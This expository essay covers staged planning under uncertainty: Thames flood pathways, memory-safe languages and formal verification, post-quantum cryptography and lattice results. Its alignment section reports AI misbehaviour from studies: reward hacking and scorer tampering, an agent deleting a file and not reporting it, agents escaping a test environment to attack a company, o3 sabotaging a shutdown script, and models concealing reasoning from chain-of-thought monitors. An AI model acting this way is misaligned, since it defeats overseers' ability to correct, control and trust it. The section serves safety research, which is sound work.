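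These changes are probably a long way off. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports projections by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. But the researchers' worst case, in which ice sheets become unstable, is a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300, three times the limit that the Thames planners identified.

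Some critics of pathways planning argue that it encourages small steps, because planners begin with the existing defence and ask what comes next. Haasnoot and colleagues offer two remedies. Planners can test their measures against much more extreme conditions to see where a series of small steps leads to a dead end, or they can start with the city they want in 2150 and work backwards to the decisions that must come first. Neither remedy helps much if the necessary land already has houses on it, so reserving land early is often the most valuable part of a staged plan.

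### What a decade of studies has found

Haasnoot and colleagues analysed 238 papers on adaptive pathways from the decade up to 2023. Of these, 167 contained a case study, mostly from richer countries, with few from Africa or South America. The most common subjects were coasts and farming. They conclude that the approach is moving from theory into practice, citing official guidance in countries such as Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and regions that are drawing up plans.

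Despite the many papers, evidence of practical use is limited. Only 68 of the 167 case studies involved stakeholders, and Haasnoot and colleagues caution that even those studies did not necessarily lead to a plan. They cite a separate survey of coastal adaptation that found pathways-like studies in 8 of 61 regions. Some of their own evidence comes from their professional contacts, and two of them helped develop the method they reviewed.

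Planners who have used adaptive pathways tend to like them. In a survey, people who drew up the Delta Programme's strategies rated the approach 4.6 out of 5 for bringing long-term goals into short-term decisions. They found it hardest to determine when a measure would stop working, to put a value on flexibility and to untangle how measures affected one another. In a larger survey at a conference on the programme, 47% approved of how the programme used pathways to make later switches easier, and 43% worried about keeping it adaptable once ministries and local governments took over. These results come from Bloemen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Dutch and Thames plans.

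These surveys measure whether planners find the method useful, not whether places with staged plans suffer less flood damage or spend less than they would have with a conventional plan. That is hard to find out because severe floods are rare and the governments that adopt such plans tend to be already rich and well organised. An official evaluation of the Delta Programme in 2016 concluded that it was too early to say how much adaptability had helped in carrying out the plan. On the Thames, the reviews have moved two important deadlines while the existing defences are still effective, which is good evidence that the monitoring works. The agency has not yet chosen a successor to the barrier.

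## Removing whole classes of weakness, as in cybersecurity

London's flood planners can watch tide levels for decades before they have to choose a new barrier, but computer security engineers have no similar measurement to watch. In 2024, researchers and companies added about 40,000 newly found flaws to CVE, the public catalogue of software weaknesses, and nobody could have predicted in January which ones criminals would use.

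But attacks have a lot in common. An intruder usually has to exploit a flaw or steal a password, move from the first computer to something valuable, and then copy, encrypt or destroy it. Engineers can work on these shared steps, much as vaccine researchers study a family of viruses. They can eliminate a whole class of flaw, limit what an intruder can do after breaking in, or design systems with parts that are quick to replace when they fail.

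### Memory errors and the languages that prevent them

In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and web browsers, programmers have to manage a program's memory themselves. Suppose a program reserves room for a name of 16 letters and someone sends 40. If the programmer didn't include a length check, the program writes the other 24 letters over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those letters carefully may be able to take control of the program. In another common error, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up.

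The security company ThreatDown says that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, easier to reach over a network and more likely to attract attackers. Google (2021) reported that memory errors made up about 70% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, despite its efforts to find and fix them.

*Memory-safe languages* prevent most of these errors. Java and Kotlin manage memory automatically while a program runs, with some loss of speed and control. Rust does much of the checking earlier, when its compiler translates the programmer's text into machine instructions. The compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory after releasing it. Google began supporting Rust for Android's own code in 2021.

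The number of memory vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's figures show that memory vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%.

Rust can account for only part of the decline. Google's developers added little Rust before 2023, yet the count had already dropped to 85 in 2022. Java, Kotlin and better tools for catching errors probably caused much of the early decline.

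Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code. People find and fix flaws as code ages, so new code has the most. Google estimates that five-year-old code has a third to a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Writing new code in a safer language therefore prevents flaws where they would be most common, while the old code slowly improves.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. Google found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. One case is weak evidence, but even a rate five times higher would be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. A bigger reason for doubt is that researchers have had less time to search the Rust code.

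Google caught that one flaw before release. It was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code in which programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks, for example to control hardware. Android's memory manager, which puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw. Google keeps such older defences for the code that Rust can't protect.

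The change has also saved Google work. Its developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they undo medium and large Rust changes a quarter as often. Rust may be close to a no-regret measure for new code written by trained staff. But Google was comparing its own teams, which may have chosen Rust for projects that suited it.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a cash machine that pays out before checking the balance might never crash. Log4Shell, one of the worst flaws of recent years, was in logging software written in Java, a memory-safe language. If an attacker got the software to record a certain line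 of text, it would fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it.

Google also has other kinds of flaws to fix. The total in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) covers flaws of every kind.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Programmers normally look for flaws by running tests, but tests cover only the inputs that programmers try. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits. It used to be too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

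In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had written such proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs borrow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks and went roughly as follows:

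1. Take an existing *fuzz test*, a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes.
2. Turn the test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes.
3. Have Claude write a proof of the statement, fixing the library first if it has a bug.
4. Check every step of the proof with Rocq, a program built for that purpose.

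Rocq rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The statement Claude proved still requires trust, and it is narrower than "this library is secure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits. The proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries and assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, a type that few phones or office computers use. They concern only crashes and similar failures, so a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

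The proofs also depend on a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a way to steal secrets from correctly written programs by measuring tiny differences in processor timing. If the description covered only what each instruction computes, the proofs would not rule out such an attack.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties someone has proved. A bug report is easy to confirm, but a proof about all possible inputs can fail if any of its assumptions is wrong. The history of CompCert, a compiler with a famous proof, supports the argument. In 2011, researchers tested it with random programs and found bugs in parts that the proof did not cover. In the verified core, they found none of the errors they had found in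 every other compiler they tested.

Proofs can also cover much more than crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property is that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. People need to examine only the definitions that the proof takes for granted, which run to about 26,000 lines. But the proofs would not have prevented a user's mistake like the one in March 2025, when the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal chat about air strikes.

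Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI could let defenders prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to fix them. That is plausible for crashes and for protocols with exact rules, but proof is much harder for software whose owners cannot say exactly what it should do.

### Limiting the damage from any break-in

Since some attackers will get in, organisations also prepare for a successful attack. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya entered the shipping company Maersk's network through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread between computers using a Windows flaw and stolen passwords, so it could infect even those with the latest fixes. Maersk had about 150 copies of the server that controlled who could log in, but these synchronised with one another, and the attack wiped nearly all of them. One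 copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

*Separated networks* could have kept the damage to one part of the company, because computers in one division could not have reached those in another without passing a security check. An offline backup would have preserved a copy of the data, as the power cut in Ghana did. Both measures would have been just as useful against a different attack.

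#### What reduces losses

The effect of such controls is hard to measure because companies that attackers target heavily also tend to spend more on security, so a simple comparison can make security look harmful. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme found this problem in several studies, including some in which organisations that installed updates suffered more break-ins. Security was associated with fewer break-ins once researchers accounted for each organisation's exposure.

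The clearest results are for *multi-factor authentication*, which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code or a physical key. In a 2019 study by Google and two universities, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. No one who used only physical security keys fell victim. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of losing control of an account by more than 99%.

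Insurance data give a much smaller figure. A 2023 report by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. It found that organisations using multi-factor authentication for all important access were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. Those that fixed serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one. The strongest association was with *hardening*, which means switching off unneeded features and choosing safe settings. Organisations that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident.

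The Microsoft and Marsh results can both be right, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh counted organisations. A company that protects 99% of its accounts may still be breached, since an intruder needs only one unprotected way in. In 2024, criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills, through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication, and obtained data on about 190 million people.

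Marsh's figures come from organisations that buy insurance and describe their own defences, and a company that hardens its computers probably does other things well too. The British government's statement that organisations with its Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims is also based on insurance data and has the same problem. Coalition, another insurer, scans its customers' systems from outside instead of relying on their descriptions. In its 2023 claims, businesses with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim, but they may differ from other businesses in many ways.

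The security company Sophos surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. In the 2024 results, 94% said the attackers had also tried to compromise their backups. The median cost of recovery was $3 million where the attackers succeeded and $375,000 where the backups survived. The difference shows how important it is to keep backups out of an intruder's reach, though attackers who reach the backups have probably done more damage elsewhere too, which would also raise the cost.

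Randomised experiments are rare. The best-known one tested phishing training, a popular measure, by sending fake phishing messages to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. The failure rate among trained staff was only 1.7% lower than among untrained staff.

There is good evidence that physical keys protect accounts, and fairly consistent evidence for hardening and prompt patching. I know of no equally good comparison for separated networks.

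 The case for them rests mainly on incidents such as Maersk's.

### Hurried patching and its costs

Organisations once had weeks to install an important *patch* (a correction to a program). Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months beforehand, but the victims had not installed it.

In October 2026, users of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had almost no time to prepare for attacks on two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Researchers had found the flaws using AI models, and word leaked early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before PHP's developers released patches on October 21. Some website owners took their sites offline while they waited for the patches.

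*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day. Some programmers suggested switching off certain kinds of file upload, but a PHP developer warned that only the patch would fix the problem. The patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the attack was rumoured to work on versions as old as PHP 5, released in 2004.

An intruder who used the flaws would have had only the permissions that the website's owner had given PHP. The intruder would have gained much less on a server where PHP could read only public pages than on one where it could read every customer record. Owners could have set those permissions years earlier without knowing about the flaws.

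By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. The rapid patching may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a further flaw that had no emergency patch.

Patching in a hurry can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA), during the week of November 11 to 17, 2026, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple that week, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Only the NSA's outage has a known link to patching, and the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported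 that officials and companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause.

A clearer case is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, it could have stopped after the first crashes.

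Testing a patch takes time, so a company has to weigh a faulty patch against a break-in. Suppose two days of testing would reduce the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage would cost £200,000. Waiting then saves an average of 1.5% × £200,000 = £3,000. If a break-in would cost £2 million, and r is the chance of one during those two days, waiting is worthwhile only if

r × £2,000,000 < £3,000

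so r must be below 0.15%. That may be true of an obscure flaw, but hardly of one that attackers are already trying to use. If the company had separated its networks so that a break-in would cost only £200,000, the threshold would rise to 1.5%. Limiting the damage in advance thus gives a company more time to test its patches.

### Making cryptography replaceable

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics a program relies on, so patching the program can't correct them. When a browser connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key using *public-key cryptography*, which depends on a problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. In RSA, an older system still in wide use, the problem is finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve this problem quickly.

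Nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to do this. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists, so it may already be too late to protect those messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore began looking for replacements, known as *post-quantum cryptography*, in 2016.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use *lattices*, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper, but mathematicians believe it is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

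NIST did not want all its standards to depend on that belief. Its third standard, SLH-DSA, is a signature system that relies on hash functions, which scramble data, instead of lattices. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, SLH-DSA and HQC might still be safe.

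Caution was justified. In July 2022, NIST kept a system called SIKE as a candidate for a future standard. Later that month, two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another candidate. No system in everyday use depended on HAWK.

A backup is useful only to people who can switch to it. *Cryptographic agility* means designing a system so that its owner can replace one method with another without rebuilding the rest. The owner needs to:

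- keep a list of everywhere the system uses cryptography
- have programs request encryption through one shared component, so that engineers can change the method in one place
- label each message with the method that protects it
- leave room for larger keys and signatures
- be able to update devices after selling them

Without this work, replacement can take decades. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers intended. Others produced two different files with the same fingerprint in 2017, and NIST's deadline for retiring SHA-1 is the end of 2030.

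Agility can also create openings for attackers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported weak encryption from the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using it by interfering with the start of a connection. Since then, some designers have preferred to support only one set of methods at a time. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, works this way, and its developers would replace the whole set in a new version if one method failed. An agile system therefore must be able to drop old methods as well as add new ones.

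### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's mathematical results about lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the verdict of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, some of whom had received the results two weeks earlier.

The main result is a quantum attack that exploits the repeating algebraic pattern in the grid of a *structured* lattice. Designers use this pattern because it makes keys smaller and calculations faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use it.

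A structured lattice of this kind consists of k blocks of size n. Cryptographers had expected the time for an attack to grow roughly exponentially with n. The new attack takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which for a fixed k grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases an exponential time of 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If the multiple is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the quasi-polynomial time increases only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

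These numbers illustrate only how the computation grows. The actual amount also depends on the multiple, which is enormous in practice. CIRG says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach. The new attack's advantage appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k.

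Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on *unstructured* lattices, which lack the pattern. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured systems. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move, starting with their most critical systems. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in calling for a fast move.

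#### What a replaceable design is worth

Suppose a bank moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA could spend an extra £2 million to make its cryptography replaceable. If it later had to abandon those algorithms, switching would cost £3 million instead of £15 million. Ignoring interest, the extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of having to switch is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. A bank that put the chance at 10% before November 2026 might have declined. If the lattice results raised its estimate to 20%, it should now go ahead, even though nobody has broken either algorithm.

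The calculation leaves out time, which may matter more than money. A bank that can switch in six months instead of five years would spend far less time exposed.

However, switching protects only what comes afterwards. This is usually enough for signatures, since a bank can stop accepting the old ones, but not for secret messages, which a spy may already have recorded. CIRG therefore also encourages *hybrids*, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. Many websites already combine ML-KEM with an older method, which protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. But a quantum computer could break the older method too, so this pairing adds little against the kind of attack Anthropic found. Combining ML-KEM with HQC would protect against it better.

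Systems based on different mathematics can be less efficient. A public key for FrodoKEM, an unstructured lattice system, is about 12 times as large as one for the smallest version of ML-KEM. CIRG still advises NIST and other bodies to standardise more varied systems, even if this means losing some efficiency.

The results show that the danger NIST was guarding against is realistic, and they give organisations a chance to practise switching to a backup before they need to. Commvault's *Why Anthropic’s Lattice Breakthrough Validates, Rather Than Derails, NIST’s Post-Quantum Strategy* goes too far in presenting them as proof that NIST's diversified approach works, since nobody has yet had to switch.

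### Opponents who adapt

Attackers have found ways around general defences too. When more companies kept good backups and could refuse to pay for locked files, ransomware gangs began stealing the files first and threatening to publish them. Criminals built fake login pages that passed login codes to the real site within seconds when more people started using the codes. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber by sending a contractor repeated login requests until the contractor approved one.

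These responses make the defences less valuable but not worthless. A gang that has to steal files before locking them needs more time inside the network, where someone may notice it. Removing memory errors pushes attackers towards flaws that are usually harder to exploit. A defence's value depends on how much worse the attacker's next-best method is, so counting the attacks it blocks will overstate that value.

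Some defences are more durable because they don't depend on surprising the attacker. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Physical security keys meet this standard against fake login pages. The key's reply is valid only for the website the browser is visiting, so a criminal who forwards it from a fake page to the real site can't use it to log in, even if they know exactly how the key works.

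A defence that everyone uses can become a target. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024, someone who had spent more than two years earning the trust of a volunteer programmer put a back door into XZ Utils, a small tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logging in took half a second longer than usual. Only the newest versions contained the back door, so people who had updated fastest were most at risk.

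## Choosing alignment research before the failure mode is known

Security engineers have decades of break-ins to learn from. Alignment researchers have only a few years of incidents, and they have to choose projects for AI models that nobody has built yet. They can, however, examine what each project takes for granted:

1. Name the assumption that the research needs.
2. Describe the futures in which that assumption is false.
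3. Say what would still be useful in those futures.

Suppose a shop has an alarm that goes off when someone walks in wearing a mask, because the owner assumes robbers wear masks. If robbers stop wearing them, the alarm won't go off, but if it includes a camera, the owner will still have pictures of every visitor.

This test extends the assumption-based planning described earlier. The third step matters more for research than for a sea wall, because a failed research project can leave behind software, data and trained people. The test doesn't show how likely an assumption is to fail, but the history of alignment research gives some idea of what tends to last.

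### Five problems from 2016

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five ways an AI system could cause accidents. Their running example was an imaginary cleaning robot.

*Reward hacking* means earning a good score without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might stop looking. Reward hacking is now common. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Rates can differ widely even within one company, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, nearly eightfold less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

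In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they cheat in an office, where the tasks are different. A model might also cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested.

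The robot might also knock over a vase because nobody told it to be careful, which the 2016 paper calls a *negative side effect*. Faisal describes a modern equivalent from Gray Swan's tests. An agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does. Companies now face this problem daily, because agents work through long tasks faster than anyone can read their records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another.

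*Safe exploration* concerns the risk that a robot learning by trial and error will try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The closest recent cases happened during testing, when the agents were no longer learning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand.

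AISI also had an incident when it gave agents internet access for a hacking test and, in a few runs, they acted against real people and systems. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. The 2016 paper had suggested similar remedies, including simulated surroundings and human supervision.

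The fifth problem, *distributional shift*, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. A robot that learned to clean offices might be dangerous in a factory. The nearest recent evidence concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But attackers design jailbreaks, whereas the 2016 paper was mostly about unfamiliar conditions that arise by themselves.

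The first three problems therefore describe present failures almost exactly, and the other two describe them loosely. The paper deliberately left out misuse and did not anticipate how often models would recognise they were being tested.

The paper mainly assumed that developers would train powerful systems by rewarding them. This looked doubtful for a few years. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, so it had no reward to hack. Reward hacking returned when companies began rewarding language models for solving mathematical and programming tasks. The paper's definitions were still useful, but few of its proposed technical fixes seem to have carried over from simulated robots and simple games to language models. Ten years of warning did not prevent the problem, as the rate of 62.8% shows.

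This is also a flattering example, because people remember the paper partly for being right. Two other projects from the same period had more mixed results.

### Learning from preferences, and the theory of ideal agents

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to train a system on a goal that nobody could write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that fitted these choices. It assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

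eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ ÷ (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If A scores one point more than B, a person should prefer A 73% of the time, rising to 88% if the gap is two points. The robot then practised getting high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Companies later used the same method to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. It worked for language models that did not exist in 2017, and few pieces of alignment research have had as much practical use.

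The method assumes that people can tell which of two results is better. The researchers saw this assumption fail almost immediately, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so by putting its hand between the object and the camera. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' ratings had contributed. The assumption will fail more often as models do work that few people can judge. The reward model would still be useful with better judges, whether experts with more time or other AI systems.

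The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a more theoretical approach, studying idealised agents with clear goals and unlimited time to think. Its researchers asked how such an agent should reason about itself and whether it would let people switch it off. They assumed advanced AI would resemble these agents closely enough for theorems about them to apply. Developers instead built large neural networks whose goals, if they have any, are hard to identify. In 2020, MIRI said the main line of its newer research had largely failed, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priority.

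Some of the ideas have stayed relevant. In 2015, MIRI researchers and a colleague wrote about the problem of AI systems resisting being switched off. Ten years later Palisade Research, a testing organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown. The theory described the danger but gave no method for removing it from a trained network. It could become more useful if future systems behave more like ideal agents.

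In all three cases, descriptions of problems outlasted most proposed solutions. Preference learning is the exception, perhaps because it needed only a system that could be trained and a person who could compare two results.

### What current methods assume

| Method | Assumption | How it could fail | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Models write down the steps that matter | They do the work internally, or leave things out | Systems for monitoring actions |
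| Interpretability | People can work out what a model's internal activity means | A convincing explanation is wrong | Tools for narrower questions |
| Behavioural tests | Models act the same way in tests and in use | Models recognise tests | Evidence of the faults that did appear |
| Deliberately flawed models | Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Natural flaws arise differently | A way to compare detection methods |

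### The weakening of visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps and raise an alarm if they contain, say, a plan to alter a test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity. They recommended using it alongside other methods and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

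*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the assumption behind chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions that must all hold, and gives each one a failure mode and an indicator to watch. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which may fail because the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

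In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. This was encouraging because such models would have difficulty hiding a plan in their reasoning.

By the end of the year, the outlook for monitoring was worse. When AISI gave models mathematical problems without letting them write down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill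 and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain why. Developers first train a model to predict text, and they measure its errors as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Later training with rewards, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what it writes.

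draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. If the link holds, developers weaken this safety method whenever they improve their models in the usual way. But OpenAI warns that its measures are imperfect, and a model that can work without writing may still write. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning.

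Researchers may be able to repair some of the damage. Punishing a model for writing about cheating is risky, because OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that this could teach the model to cheat without mentioning it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps predict the model's final output. Their method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made to reason less informatively, and all three improved. Nobody has shown that it works on the strongest commercial models, whose reasoning may have become hard to read for other reasons.

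A decline in how much reasoning a model shows is less dangerous if someone notices it. In September 2026, safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra showed less of its reasoning than earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist and others had asked developers to report such changes in a 2025 paper. OpenAI has since published its own measurements, which give researchers some warning that they need other methods.

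### Why interpretability teams changed their priorities

*Interpretability* researchers study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it works. Anthropic's team long hoped to divide the whole network into understandable parts and describe how they work together. In 2025, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw a real possibility that researchers could understand AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of alignment research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on this kind of analysis.

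Two leading teams have since moved away from the full version of that goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by progress on full explanations, and found that most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and complex tasks. It now chooses practical problems, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

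Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model completely, and models were already misbehaving in ways that Anthropic needed to investigate, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team also worried that people would soon learn less from what models wrote, which made it more urgent to examine the models' internals.

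One of the newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information.

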